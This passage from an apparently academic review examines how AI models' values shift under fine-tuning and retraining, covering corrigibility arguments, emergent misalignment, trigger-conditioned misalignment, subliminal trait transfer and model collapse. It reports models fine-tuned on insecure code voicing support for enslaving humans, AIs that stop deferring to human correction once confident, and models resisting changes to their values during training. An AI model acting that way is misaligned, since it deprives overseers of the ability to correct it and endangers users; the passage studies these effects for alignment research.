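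Dearnaley lists three requirements for convergence. The AI must be willing to change its goals. The process of change must be directed at human values, so the AI must already care about them. The changes must also make progress overall without leaving the basin, so each new version must still accept the argument for further correction.

The requirement that the AI already care is the weak point. An assistant that wants only approval isn't trying to fulfil its makers' intentions, so it can agree that its verdict reveals nothing about them. Dearnaley concedes part of this, since he thinks an AI as self-interested as an evolved animal might accept his reasoning and keep its goals anyway. He also thinks training on human text makes such self-interest likely by default. He defines the edge of the basin as the point where an AI's self-interest exactly balances the force of the argument and its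 concern for its makers, but this doesn't establish where that point lies.

He also reports that GPT-4 could reproduce much of the argument when he asked about its main steps. But this is evidence of knowledge, and the dispute is about motivation. The basin could be very wide for errors in an AI's beliefs about human values and much narrower for errors in its goals.

### When deference runs out

Uncertainty about values is also supposed to make an AI accept correction. *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference*, an essay on the work of the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) at Berkeley, compares an AI's goal to a message in an envelope that the AI hasn't read. If the AI is making paperclips and someone tells it the message says to make staples, it will switch. The *problem of fully updated deference* is that the AI accepts correction only while it expects to learn something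 from people.

Suppose an action is worth +10 if the AI is right about what people want and −10 if it is wrong, and the AI gives itself a probability p of being right. Acting without asking has an expected value of 10(2p − 1). The AI could instead ask a person, who answers wrongly with probability e, and do nothing if the person objects. This has an expected value of 10(p − e). Asking is better only when the AI thinks it is more likely to be wrong than the person is (1 − p > e). With e = 0.05 and p = 0.8, asking is worth 7.5 and acting alone is worth 6. With p = 0.99, asking is worth 9.4 and acting alone is worth 9.8.

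If the AI's confidence is justified, ignoring the person produces better results on average, so *Is CIRL a promising agenda* does not treat permanent deference as essential, as long as the AI does good things. Dearnaley likewise expects a value learner to accept correction only until it has fully updated.

But the learner in the student example put the odds at a trillion to one in favour of the wrong value. It would stop deferring when it most needed correction and would dismiss the student's objections as mistakes. Deference therefore offers little protection against a bad model of human error, because the same model determines how seriously the AI takes an objection. A CHAI member commenting on *IRL in General Environments* denied that the group plans to infer one true utility function and then rely on it.

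### Continual training without a posterior

Christiano has also described a situation in which continual training could keep an AI's behaviour acceptable without a posterior over values. In 2021 he called a situation *low-stakes* if a few decisions can't matter much, so only average performance over a long period matters. Developers can then keep scoring a sample of the AI's decisions and training it on the scores. If circumstances change and the AI starts to behave badly, further training corrects it before it does much harm.

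For some simple models, a standard result about gradient descent supports this. The loss must be convex, meaning bowl-shaped with no separate valleys, and the step size must be suitable. If the model takes one gradient step after each of T decisions, its total loss exceeds that of the best fixed setting by at most DG√T, where D is the largest distance between two settings and G is the steepest slope of the loss. If D and G are both 1, the excess over a million decisions is at most 1,000, which averages 0.001 per decision. This guarantee is far weaker than a total of 6.9 nats, but it needs neither a prior nor a posterior. Neural networks don't have convex losses, so applying the idea to them assumes that training will work about as well in practice.

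Suppose circumstances change ten times over a million decisions, and each time the AI makes 1,000 bad decisions before training corrects it. Then 1% of its decisions are bad. That rate may be tolerable if the mistakes are answers of the wrong length, but not if a single mistake could do permanent damage or disable the training process. Christiano's definition excludes such cases by assumption.

The scores must also reflect what people value. If raters prefer the worse answer 60% of the time, continual training will make the AI worse. The AI's influence on raters is even harder to deal with, because it can build up over many decisions that are harmless on their own. Each conversation with Bob may matter little, but together they could win him over, and he would then give the AI excellent scores.

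## How do a model's values change when it is fine-tuned?

Fine-tuning an assistant to change one kind of answer may also change its other answers, because they all depend on the same weights. The persona selection model, which treats each training example as evidence about the assistant's character, predicts these side effects. According to Marks and colleagues, a language model learns the possible characters during pretraining, because it can't continue a story about a man competing with his friend for a job without some idea of what the man wants.

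For a training example with prompt x and answer y, Bayes' rule gives

P(character | x, y) ∝ P(y | x, character) × P(character | x)

Suppose the assistant starts with a 98% probability of being a careful programmer, 1.9% of being a careless one and 0.1% of being a malicious one. When a user asks for code, the careful programmer leaves a security hole 1% of the time, the careless one 20% and the malicious one 80%. One training example with a hole in it lowers the probability of "careful" to 68%. After three such examples, "careful" is below 1%, "careless" is at 23% and "malicious" is at 77%.

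The examples contain only code, but they also change the forecast for other topics. If the malicious character gives harmful marriage advice half the time and the other two never do, the chance of such advice rises from 0.05% to 38%. But if the users had asked for code with a security hole, perhaps for a class, all three characters would have been about equally likely to provide it, and the probabilities would hardly have changed.

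The same reasoning applies when a developer chooses examples to correct an assistant. An assistant can keep its instructions confidential by saying that it doesn't know them or that it can't share them. The first answer is a lie, so Marks and colleagues expect training on it to make the assistant more willing to lie in general.

### Emergent misalignment

In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks, each answered with code that had an undisclosed security hole. They then asked the model eight open-ended questions, such as what it would do as ruler of the world, and used GPT-4o to score the answers for harm. The fine-tuned model gave misaligned answers 20% of the time, while the original model gave none. Some answers said that AI should enslave humans, and others praised Nazi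 ideology. The rate was about 50% for GPT-4.1, a later OpenAI model, and close to zero for weaker models.

Betley and colleagues call this *emergent misalignment*. The rate depends heavily on the questions asked. Nadaf (2026) points out in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* that the rate was only 6% on a wider set of 48 questions that Betley's group had fixed in advance.

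Three controls help to explain the effect. Fine-tuning on secure code did not cause it. Neither did fine-tuning on the same insecure code when the prompts openly asked for security holes, for example for educational purposes. So the code alone can't be responsible, and Betley and colleagues suggest that the effect depends on the intent the code implies. In the third control, models trained to comply with harmful requests did comply but did not become broadly misaligned, which makes sense if compliance is weak evidence of malice.

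Developers can use the second control as a remedy, called *inoculation prompting*. They rewrite the training prompts to ask for the unwanted behaviour, so that producing it no longer suggests a bad character.

The effect also occurs with harmless traits. In an example of *weird generalization*, Marks and colleagues describe a model that learned to use archaic names for birds and then stated that the United States has 38 states, which was true only between 1876 and 1889. A nineteenth-century author would use those names and give that number, though no obvious rule connects birds to states.

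Changing a model's factual beliefs about an assistant can also change how the assistant behaves. Marks and colleagues cite an experiment in which researchers trained a model on many paraphrases of the claim that an assistant called Pangolin responds in German. When told to act as Pangolin, the model answered in German, although it had seen no examples of Pangolin doing so.

*Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) instead describes the effect as narrow fine-tuning eroding a model's safety alignment. Erosion can't be the whole explanation, because Betley and colleagues found misaligned answers in a model that had only been pretrained before the fine-tuning and so had no safety training to lose. It gave misaligned answers even more often than the post-trained version did. The comparison is rough, since the pretrained model answered everything with code and the researchers had to present their questions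 as part of a web application. Some of its answers also counted as both insecure code and misalignment.

Betley and colleagues report that when other researchers mixed secure and insecure code, at least 75% of the examples had to be insecure to cause emergent misalignment. This fits the Bayesian account surprisingly well. In the example above, carelessness is the best explanation if between about 7% and 50% of a large dataset has security holes. Malice becomes the best explanation only above 50%, and different assumptions about the characters could raise that threshold to 75%.

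### Where the Bayesian account fails

Bayes' rule predicts a much more extreme result than Betley and colleagues found. In the example, ten insecure answers raise the probability of "malicious" above 99.99%, so 6,000 should leave virtually no doubt. Yet 80% of GPT-4o's answers were still acceptable. Perhaps the character that training favors behaves badly only some of the time, or perhaps training gives each example far less than its full weight, as in a tempered posterior. With the numbers above, just two examples at full weight would produce harmful advice 21% of the time.

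The order of the data also matters, which it shouldn't in Bayesian learning. Betley and colleagues cite evidence that further training on a smaller number of harmless examples greatly reduces emergent misalignment, even if those examples come from a different narrow task. A Bayesian learner that had seen thousands of insecure answers would need a lot of evidence to change its beliefs. As in the one-number model of SGD, the most recent data seem to have more influence.

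The insecure-code models, including ones that had seemed unaffected, gave misaligned answers more often when asked to answer in the form of a Python program. Betley and colleagues also produced models that were misaligned only when the prompt contained a particular trigger, such as a specific word. The formula can allow for this, because the probability of each character may depend on the prompt x. But then the model learns in post-training which character to expect in each situation, rather than one character for the assistant in all of them, so a test in one situation may reveal little about the others.

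Marks and colleagues think that a strict version of the theory, in which fine-tuning only conditions the model's predictions on new evidence, is too strong. In one experiment, they had Claude Sonnet 4.5 continue a user's message in which the user is about to toss a coin. Heads means that the assistant gets a probability puzzle, and tails means that it has to help poison a city's water supply. The model wrote "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time, while its pretrained version was typically near 50% for each. How a coin lands doesn't depend on whether the assistant dislikes harmful tasks, so post-training must have changed more than the model's beliefs about the assistant's character.

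### Is there one new character?

If fine-tuning selects a malicious character, that character's behaviour and how it describes itself should be consistently related. Weckauff, Zhang and Andriushchenko (2026), in *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona*, tested this by fine-tuning Qwen 2.5 32B on six sets of bad answers. They checked for harm by asking 350 questions ten times each and scoring the worst answer to each. They also showed the model descriptions of an aligned AI and a misaligned one and asked which it resembled more.

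Models trained on risky financial advice, bad medical advice or dangerous sports advice chose the misaligned description in 96–100% of trials and gave at least one harmful answer to 87–93% of the questions. Models trained on insecure code, bad security advice or bad legal advice always chose the *aligned* description, yet they gave at least one harmful answer to 65%, 97% and 92% of the questions, respectively. When Weckauff and colleagues showed the insecure-code model one of its own answers next to an alternative, it picked its own answer 97% of the time if that answer was harmless, but only 14% if it was very harmful.

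A defender of persona selection could plausibly reply that a saboteur who hides security holes would also claim to be trustworthy. But the theory can explain either result afterwards, so it didn't predict which one would occur. Weckauff and colleagues suggest that some datasets change a model's harmful behaviour without much changing how it describes itself. In a preliminary analysis, they found that harmful behaviour and self-description correspond to nearly independent directions in the network's activity.

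They also fine-tuned models on bad advice and on 600 examples in which the assistant claims to be conscious, varying which came first. When the bad advice came first, the consciousness examples then reduced both harmful answers and self-reported misalignment. When the bad advice came last, harmful answers hardly changed and self-reported misalignment rose. The effects of the two datasets therefore depended on their order, which cannot happen under Bayes' rule if the evidence is otherwise the same.

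Fine-tuning might damage all the characters a model can play, as well as changing which one it plays by default. If a user asks a model to play a particular nurse, a change in its default character should make little difference to the nurse's answers. Costa and Vicente (2026), in *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment*, asked models from four families to answer 30 questions about morality as each of 100 characters, ten times per question. They compared the original models with versions fine-tuned on secure or insecure code.

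After training on insecure code, the characters gave more extreme answers. The share of GPT-4o's ratings at either end of the six-point scale rose from 19% to 73%. The characters also answered less consistently when asked the same question repeatedly. In 109 of 3,000 combinations of character and question, GPT-4o's highest and lowest ratings were at least four points apart, compared with none for the original model. None of the four families showed a clear loss of general knowledge.

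Costa and Vicente call this *persona-model collapse*, but much of it also happened after training on secure code, which raised GPT-4o's share of extreme ratings to 48%. Across the four families, the consistency measure fell by an average of 60% after secure code and 75% after insecure code. So narrow fine-tuning seems to degrade a model's characters even when the data are harmless, and harmful data make this worse. Selection among intact characters can't explain either effect.

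Nadaf looked for the new character inside a model before any harmful fine-tuning. He gave Qwen 2.5 14B the same answer twice, once after a prompt that described the speaker as dangerously reckless and once after one that described the speaker as cautious. The difference in the network's activity gave a small set of directions, which were similar across four unrelated topics.

When Nadaf removed these directions from the network's activity throughout fine-tuning on bad advice, misaligned answers fell from 27.7% to zero. Removing the same number of random directions left the rate at 27.5%. Adding the directions to the original model, with no fine-tuning, produced misaligned answers up to 45.4% of the time. This is good evidence that fine-tuning used something the network already contained.

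It is less clear that this something is a character from pretraining. Nadaf found the directions in a post-trained model, so post-training could have created them. The model with the directions removed also failed to learn the bad advice it was training on, so it may simply have lost the ability to represent a bad adviser. Removing the directions after fine-tuning eliminated only about a third of the misaligned answers. The control that best supports the Bayesian account also did not work in this model, because insecure code with an educational purpose led to misaligned answers at least as often as plain insecure code did. All these results come from a single model.

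Nadaf also tested whether the same amount of bad data has a larger effect when it covers more subjects. Under Bayes' rule it should, because someone who gives bad advice about medicine, money and sport is more likely to be reckless in general than someone who is wrong only about medicine. Spreading the data over four subjects increased the model's probabilities for misaligned answers by more than the separate effects could explain. But the difference in how often the model gave misaligned answers, 27% against an average of 15% for single subjects, was not reliable.

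### Traits that spread without visible evidence

Fine-tuning can give a model a new character even when the data contain only faint evidence of that character. Betley and colleagues told GPT-4o to be evil and misaligned and had it continue number sequences. They then fine-tuned another copy on about 15,000 of the results, without the instruction. That copy also gave misaligned answers, mostly to questions in the same format as the training data. Copies trained on numbers from an ordinary or a helpful GPT-4o gave almost none. The misaligned copy's training data still contained a clue that a reader could find, because numbers with bad associations, such as 666 and 911, appeared often.

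In *subliminal learning*, a model acquires a trait by training on another model's output, even though that output has no apparent connection to the trait. This happens when the two models started from the same weights.

A network with two weights, u and v, shows how this can work. Suppose its output on number tasks is u + v and the strength of some trait is u. The teacher and the student both start with u = v = 1. Training the teacher to have the trait raises its u to 2, so its output on number tasks rises from 2 to 3. The student is then trained to output 3 as well. Both weights affect the output equally, so gradient descent raises each of them to 1.5. The trait has increased half as much in the student as in the teacher, even though the student was trained only on number tasks.

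A student that starts at u = 2.5 and v = 1.5 has an output of 4 and needs to lower it to 3. It ends at u = 2 and v = 1, so the trait becomes weaker. A similar argument applies to large networks. If the student and teacher start from the same weights, a small step towards copying the teacher's outputs cannot, to a first approximation, move the student away from the direction in which the teacher's weights moved. This is not guaranteed if they start from different weights.

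Subliminal learning is hard to explain as inference about a character. Two Bayesians with similar beliefs about people should draw similar conclusions from the same numbers, however they store those beliefs, but here the result depends on how the network stores its knowledge. Subliminal learning also means that a developer can't be sure of catching every unwanted influence by reading the data, especially if an earlier version of the same model wrote it.

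### Which stage of training sets the values?

Developers mostly fine-tune models on ordinary datasets. In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) tracked how these datasets affect a model's opinions. They drew 50 questions on each of 11 topics, such as immigration and abortion, from prompts written by people in 75 countries. At intervals during training, each model answered every question five times. GPT-4o then estimated the probability that each answer supported, opposed or was neutral on the issue, and the researchers averaged these probabilities to measure the model's stance on each topic. When the researchers checked 100 answers, they agreed with GPT-4o 92% of the time.

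The researchers used supervised fine-tuning to train four pretrained models of 3 to 8 billion weights on two popular datasets, which were meant to teach models to follow instructions, not to give them opinions. WildChat consists of real conversations with an older OpenAI model that often avoided taking sides, and 72% of its relevant answers were neutral. Alpaca contains synthetic instructions and answers, and 67% of its relevant answers were supportive. The models soon took on the stances of their data. In the smallest Llama model, WildChat raised the probability of a neutral answer on immigration by 0.38, mostly within the first tenth of training. Alpaca raised the probability of a supportive answer by 0.15.

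Bhatia and colleagues then applied preference optimisation, using two common datasets and three methods. One method was PPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm that trains against a reward model with a KL penalty. The others were direct preference optimisation (DPO) and SimPO, a variant of DPO that doesn't compare the new model with the old one. The researchers conclude that this stage changed stances little or not at all. That is somewhat overstated, since the probability of a supportive answer on climate change rose by 0.20 with PPO and 0.27 with SimPO. But most changes were smaller, and the overall pattern from supervised fine-tuning remained.

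The main reason was that the preferred and rejected answers in these datasets usually took the same stance and differed in length, tone or style. If 60% of the preferred answers and 60% of the rejected ones support a policy, the likelihood ratio is 1, so the choices provide no evidence about whether people prefer answers that support it.

Bhatia and colleagues confirmed this with synthetic data. They used a large model to write one supportive and one opposing answer to each of 9,453 prompts, then labelled the supportive answer as preferred in one experiment and the opposing answer in another. When the supportive answers were preferred, DPO raised the probability of a supportive answer on immigration by 0.53, SimPO raised it by 0.15, and PPO left it unchanged.

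When DPO's preferred answers opposed immigration, it moved the model only part of the way toward them, because the model had rarely opposed immigration before. A Bayesian update would behave similarly. Multiplying the odds by ten raises a probability of 0.50 to 0.91, but a probability of 0.05 only to 0.34.

The difference between PPO and DPO is harder to interpret as Bayesian. In theory, they have the same optimum if they use the same β and the reward model captures the preferences perfectly, but here they left the model with different opinions after training on the same preferences. Bhatia and colleagues attribute PPO's stability to its KL penalty and found that a smaller β allowed more change. So a developer's choice of settings can matter as much as what people said they preferred. The study measured only what models said about contested issues, which may not predict how they act.

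*Language Models Resist Alignment* argues that pretraining outweighs later, smaller datasets. If each of the 6,000 insecure-code examples had 300 tokens, they would total 1.8 million tokens, less than a millionth of the 6 trillion used for the largest OLMo 2 models. The examples still changed GPT-4o's behaviour easily. Most pretraining text is evidence about what characters exist and how they behave, and very little of it is about which of them the assistant is. A small dataset can therefore change the assistant's character while leaving what the model has learned about characters mostly intact. The influence of earlier training may also help explain why a few harmless examples undo so much emergent misalignment.

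Researchers have also observed models resisting changes to their values during training. This violates the assumption that the learner is passive, because the evidence used in training then depends partly on what the model is trying to preserve.

### Values or surface preferences?

Even a passive learner that updates correctly can learn the wrong lesson if the data are ambiguous. *Deep Value Benchmark* (Ashkinaze, Shen and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a patient who always chooses doctors who explain the treatment options. These doctors all happen to practise family medicine. An assistant could conclude either that the patient wants to make informed decisions or that they like family doctors.

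The benchmark deliberately creates many such coincidences. In one case, a user always prefers an AI agent that avoids harm and writes formally to one that is fair and writes informally. The model is shown 5, 20 or 40 of these choices in its prompt, then has to predict whether the user would choose a harmless but informal agent or a fair but formal one. Predicting the harmless agent means that the model has generalised the value rather than the style. Nine models from 2024 and early 2025 did this only 30% of the time on average, and all scored below the 50% expected from guessing. Larger models did slightly worse than smaller ones.

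By itself, this isn't an error in updating. Both explanations predict every choice in the prompt, so the answer depends entirely on the prior, and the models' prior favoured style. More examples shouldn't help, and the rate was 31% with 5 examples and 30% with both 20 and 40.

Even when Ashkinaze and colleagues removed the ambiguity by telling the models to generalise the underlying value, the rate rose only to 33%. Asking the models to reason first lowered it to 25%, apparently because their reasoning often focused on the surface features. The models did much better when the researchers told them which values the options represented, so their main difficulty was working out the value from the choices.

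These tests used examples in the prompt, so they don't show what fine-tuning would do. Two features also rarely coincide so perfectly in real preferences. But fine-tuning data can still contain such overlaps, for instance if most of the people who correct an assistant about fairness also write formally. The developer would then need examples that distinguish a preference for fairness from a preference for formal language, such as those people choosing a fair answer in casual language over an unfair one in formal language.

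## Does periodic retraining on all the data work better than fine-tuning?

A developer with new evidence about what people want can fine-tune the current model on it or retrain, which means training a new model from random weights on the old and new data shuffled together. Shuffling removes effects of order like those in the earlier one-number example. Retraining also avoids forgetting, because the new model is trained on the old data too.

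Retraining also lets the developer withdraw evidence. If some of last year's feedback turns out to have come from bots, the developer can leave it out of the next run, and it will have no direct effect on the new weights. With fine-tuning, the developer can only add opposing evidence, which may not cancel the effect of the bad feedback.

Retraining still produces a single setting of the weights rather than a posterior over them, so the next round of fine-tuning starts with the same problem as the last.

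### How much do a few thousand judgements count?

Pretraining usually gives every token the same weight in the loss. Suppose a developer collects 5,000 careful judgements about how an assistant should behave, each 300 tokens long. Together they contain 1.5 million tokens, which is one in every four million tokens of a 6-trillion-token corpus.

This proportion would not in itself matter to a Bayesian. A chemistry textbook of any length leaves the odds on what people want from an assistant unchanged, because its text is equally likely whatever they want. But text that bears on the same question can outweigh the new judgements. Suppose the corpus contains a million opinions on whether assistants should be brief, 40% of them in favour, while 90% of the new judgements are in favour. Pooling them raises the share in favour from 40% to 40.2%. A Bayesian who considered the judgements more reliable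 would give each of them more weight, but the loss has no term for reliability. A network could learn to forecast 90% in text that looks like the judgements and 40% elsewhere, but some other part of training would then have to determine which forecast guides the assistant.

Very rare material may leave even less trace. In *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*, Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025) mixed invented biographies into web text and trained models from scratch on the result. A model with 70 million weights learned almost none of the biographies when they made up 25% of the training tokens or less, and began to learn them once the share passed 30%. Longer training barely helped. At a 20% share, the model still had learned almost none of the biographies after training on each one about 3,000 times.

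Gu and colleagues attribute this to limited capacity. A network minimizes its total loss by storing whatever reduces loss most per unit of capacity, and rare facts may not be worth storing. The threshold falls as models grow, so these percentages don't apply to a large commercial model. The biographies were also random, so each one took up its own capacity, whereas thousands of judgements that follow from one principle should take much less capacity to store. The main lesson of the experiment is that adding data to a corpus doesn't guarantee that a model will learn it.

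Developers can repeat scarce data to raise its share of the training data. *The Finetuner's Fallacy* (2026), by the data-curation company DatologyAI, tested this with 300 million tokens each of chemistry, music notation and mathematical proofs. The researchers pretrained a 1-billion-weight model on 200 billion tokens, of which as much as 5% came from one of these sets, repeated about 33 times. They then fine-tuned the model on the same set. Mixing the set into pretraining lowered the loss on held-out specialist text by 0.8% to 2.0% and reduced forgetting, compared with saving the set for fine-tuning. Replaying general text during fine-tuning did not make up the difference.

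The surrounding web text seems to prevent overfitting. During fine-tuning, the model that had already seen the music data 33 times overfitted less than one seeing it for the first time. DatologyAI has a commercial interest in the conclusion, and the gains in loss are small. The best recipe used both stages, so these results support adding new data to pretraining as well as fine-tuning on it. Repetition still isn't a principled way to weight evidence, because the developer has to tune the number of repeats on a test set, as with the penalty in elastic weight consolidation (EWC). No such test set exists for values.

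### Continued pretraining with replay

Chen and colleagues consider full retraining too expensive for frequent updates. A cheaper option is *continued pretraining*, which trains the existing model on a large new corpus with the usual next-token loss. Developers can add replay to limit forgetting.

Ibrahim, Thérien and colleagues compared this with retraining in *Simple and Scalable Strategies to Continually Pre-train Large Language Models* (2024). They pretrained models on 300 billion tokens of the Pile, a mostly English collection from 2020, and then continued on either 300 billion tokens of a newer English collection or 200 billion tokens of German web text. The learning rate is very low by the end of pretraining, so they raised it and then lowered it over the new data. When they replayed old text, they removed an equal amount of new text to keep the computation constant. The table gives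 the loss on held-out text.

| Training | Loss on old text | Loss on new text |
|---|---|---|
| **Newer English, 10 billion weights** | | |
| Continued, no replay | 1.98 | 2.00 |
| Continued, 5% replay | 1.79 | 2.00 |
| Retrained on both | 1.72 | 2.02 |
| **German, 405 million weights** | | |
| Continued, no replay | 3.56 | 1.11 |
| Continued, 25% replay | 2.33 | 1.16 |
| Retrained on both | 2.26 | 1.25 |

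If a developer already has the first model, continuing to train it takes half as many tokens as retraining in the English case and 40% as many in the German case. With replay, the continued model's average of the two losses was within 0.02 of the retrained model's in English and identical to it in German. Ibrahim and colleagues therefore conclude that continued training matches retraining.

The order of training still had an effect that the averages don't show. In both cases the continued model was worse than the retrained one on the old text and better on the new. More replay nearly removed this effect. In the English experiment with the 405-million-weight model, both losses came within 0.01 of the retrained model's when half the tokens were old. Developers were using this approach at scale by 2024. Ibrahim and colleagues report that DeepSeek continued training one of its models on 6 trillion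 tokens with 30% replay.

A single update is an easy test for a method meant to keep a model current for years. In *TiC-LM*, Li, Armandpour and colleagues (2025) updated a model with 3 billion weights on 114 monthly crawls of the web, one at a time, from May 2013 to July 2024. For comparison, they trained seven models from scratch, with data cutoffs about two years apart, each on all the months up to its cutoff. Together, the seven models were trained on 1.16 trillion tokens. The best continual method used 440 billion, and so needed 2.6 times less computation. It used half of each month's tokens for replay and gradually lowered the peak learning rate over the years.

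On text from past months, this method almost exactly matched the series of retrained models. On text from the current month, its loss was about 0.02 lower, partly because a retrained model could be nearly two years out of date. The continual method also had more training data. By July 2024 its model had seen 440 billion tokens, while the newest retrained model had seen 220 billion. When Li and colleagues limited the continual method to 220 billion tokens, its loss on past text was 0.028 higher than that of the retrained series. Retraining therefore makes better use of a given number of tokens, but each new model has to be trained from scratch.

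Replay helped far more than EWC, the Bayesian-inspired alternative. On text from past months, the model trained only on new text had a loss 0.082 higher than the newest retrained model's. EWC reduced this gap to 0.055, and replay reduced it to 0.007. Some gaps remained even with replay. The retrained models predicted the documentation of NumPy, an old programming library, better than any continual method did. The newest retrained model also averaged 50.6 on 22 standard tests, against 49.3 for the method that matched retraining on web text.

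The result was the opposite for PyTorch, a newer library. A model trained only on the latest text predicted current documentation better than models with replay or models retrained on everything. Most of the old text predated PyTorch or described earlier versions of it. Weighting every year equally works well only if the subject has stayed the same. Some human values probably have, but opinions on a new technology can change within months. Li and colleagues suggest adding dates to training documents, which could help a model learn how opinion has changed instead of averaging over the years.

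*Replaying pre-training data improves fine-tuning* (Kotha and Liang, 2026) makes a stronger case for replay, because it found that replay can help a model learn the *new* material too. The experiments trained models with 150 million weights on 4 billion tokens, of which only 4 million were mathematics, code or instructions. Mixing general text into fine-tuning lowered the loss on the specialist text as much as using 1.87 times the specialist data would have. In models with 8 billion weights, replay raised success at navigating websites by up to 4.5% and accuracy on questions in Basque by 2%. Replay helped most when the new kind of data had been rare in pretraining, and careful judgements about an assistant's conduct are probably rare there too.

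Choosing the new data well can also save computation. *Fisher-Guided Submodular Data Selection for Continual Pre-Training of Large Language Models* (2026) trained a 1.1-billion-weight model on 1 billion selected medical tokens. This model did better than one trained on 10 billion tokens with replay, and it took 3.9 times fewer GPU-hours, including those spent selecting the data.

All these studies measured prediction, knowledge or skills. Their results make it likely that continued training with replay can keep a model's knowledge of the world, including what people value, nearly as current as retraining would. The studies did not test whether a model acts on that knowledge.

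### Doing post-training again

An assistant's conduct depends heavily on post-training. A developer generally has to repeat post-training for each new pretrained model, because fine-tuning adjusts one set of weights and a run from new random weights ends at a different set. The developer can reuse the example conversations and people's rankings of answers. But those rankings compare answers from an older model, and a more capable model may write answers unlike any that the raters saw.

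Reusing the data doesn't guarantee the same character either. After fine-tuning on Betley and colleagues' insecure code, for example, GPT-4.1 gave misaligned answers much more often than GPT-4o did. So even if a developer keeps all the evidence about values, a new model may learn different values from it.

Old training data can also support values that the developer has since revised. When a developer revises a document that sets out an assistant's values, the change affects the weights only if the developer turns it into training data. The developer can train the model on the new version and on text about an assistant that follows it, much as training on the claim that Pangolin speaks German changed how a model played Pangolin. The developer can also have people or a second model write and rank answers according to the new version.

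Suppose the developer revises the assistant's principles to require more candor about medical risks. The developer has 90,000 comparisons from before the change, in which raters preferred the more candid answer 10% of the time, and 10,000 from after it, in which they preferred it 90% of the time. In the pooled data, the more candid answer wins 18% of the time. A reward model trained on all of it would mostly reward the less candid answers that the developer no longer wants.

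In this case, the developer should not train on all the data. Chen and colleagues similarly argue that methods for what they call continual alignment have to reweight conflicting preferences, because old preferences are not all equally worth keeping. If the developer drops or relabels the outdated comparisons, retraining gives the change its full effect. But the old principle can survive in the pretraining text, since users will have posted the old assistant's answers online and some will have come to agree with them.

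### When the model has changed the data

In *Performative Prediction*, Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) studied what happens when a model's predictions change the data its successor learns from. They analysed *repeated risk minimisation*, in which a developer deploys a model, collects the resulting data, fits the best model to them, and repeats. A model is *stable* if fitting the best model to the data that result from deploying it gives the same model back.

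Retraining converges to a single stable model if

ε < γ/β

Here ε measures how far the data shift when the model changes by one unit, γ is the smallest curvature of the loss, and β is how strongly the slope of the loss responds to a change in the model or the data. So people must react only weakly to the model, and the loss must have one well-defined minimum. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey, notes that convergence is not guaranteed if any of the assumptions fails. Neural networks violate the assumption about the loss, and according to *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026), a stable model may then not exist.

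A simple case shows what convergence is worth. Suppose the average opinion on some issue would be 1 without any AI, and a model with output x shifts it to 1 + bx. Each new model copies the current opinion. If b is 0.5 and the first model copies the original opinion, the outputs are 1, 1.5, 1.75 and so on, approaching 2. In general they settle at

1 / (1 − b)

because at that value the output equals the opinion it produces. For b = 0.9 the limit is 10. For b = 1 the output rises by 1 with every retraining, and for larger b it grows faster and faster. With squared error as the loss, γ equals β and ε is b, so the theorem's condition is simply b < 1.

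At the limit, the model predicts opinion perfectly and retraining changes nothing. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* describes a stable model as one that shapes the data so that its predictions look optimal in hindsight. A stable model can therefore be wrong about what people would have thought on their own. With b = 0.9, the developer would see no error in a model whose output was ten times the opinion people started with.

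Perdomo and colleagues distinguish stability from optimality. A model is optimal if it has the lowest loss after accounting for its own effect on the data. In this example the stable model is also optimal, because its loss is zero. So the developer can't learn anything about the original opinion from either property.

Fine-tuning does no better. If the developer takes one gradient step towards the current opinion each time, the output approaches the same limit more slowly. Keeping all the old data also only delays the drift. Suppose opinion surveys are all the same size, the first is taken before the first model, and each model copies the average of all surveys so far. With b = 0.5, the tenth model's output is 1.65 instead of 2.00, and the hundredth's is 1.89, but the limit is still 2. If b is 1 or more, the output still grows without limit.

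The developer could recover the original opinion by also recording each model's output. At b = 0.5, outputs of 1 and 1.5 led to opinions of 1.5 and 1.75, and a straight line through these two points gives an opinion of 1 at an output of zero. This works only if the model's influence is linear and nothing else has changed people's minds in the meantime. A Bayesian with a hypothesis about the model's influence would do something similar. The drift requires no intention, whereas the agents described earlier chose whom to ask in order to get an easier goal.

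### Learning from a model's own text

Models also affect their successors' data directly, by writing some of it. This text violates Aitchison's condition that new data be independent of the weights. If each model learns only from the previous one's output, errors build up, a process researchers call *model collapse*.

The simple case of estimating an average shows why. Suppose the first model estimates it from 10,000 noisy examples with a variance of 1, so its estimate has a variance of 0.0001. It then generates 10,000 examples around its estimate, with the same variance, for the second model to learn from, and so on. Each generation adds another 0.0001 to the variance of the estimate, so after 100 generations the standard deviation of the error has grown from 0.01 to 0.1. *Model Collapse Demystified* (2024) derives the same steady growth for linear regression.

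If every generation instead trains on all the data so far, the error stays bounded. The 50th batch of examples makes up only a fiftieth of the total, so its random error moves the estimate by a fiftieth as much. The variance added by the nth generation is proportional to 1/n², and these contributions add up to at most 1.64 times the first one, so the standard deviation never exceeds 0.013. *Context Collapse* (2026) proves for linear regression that the expected error stays bounded when data accumulate and diverges when new data replace the old.

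Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, found the same contrast in small language models. They trained models with 9 to 125 million weights on simple children's stories, had each model write a new set of stories of the same size, and trained the next model from scratch. The loss on real stories rose with each generation when the new stories replaced the old ones, but stayed level or fell when the new stories were added to the old ones. The larger dataset explains only part of this difference, since replacing the data with an equally large synthetic set still made the models worse, though more slowly.

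Accumulating data gave less protection to models that generate images of faces. Their error still rose slowly, and details such as glasses disappeared. A similar loss in text about values would remove minority views first, while the average looked much the same.

The protection also depends on the errors being random. *Strong Model Collapse* (2024) considers synthetic data that are systematically wrong. In the example of the average, if 10% of the data are off by 1 in the same direction, the estimate will be off by 0.1 however many examples there are. The paper finds a similar lower limit on the error in linear models and concludes that more data stop helping unless the share of bad synthetic data shrinks towards zero. An assistant that consistently favours one side of an issue produces this kind of error. The drift in opinion described above does too, so keeping old data limits model collapse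 but does not stop people and models from moving together.

### Beliefs that people and models reinforce

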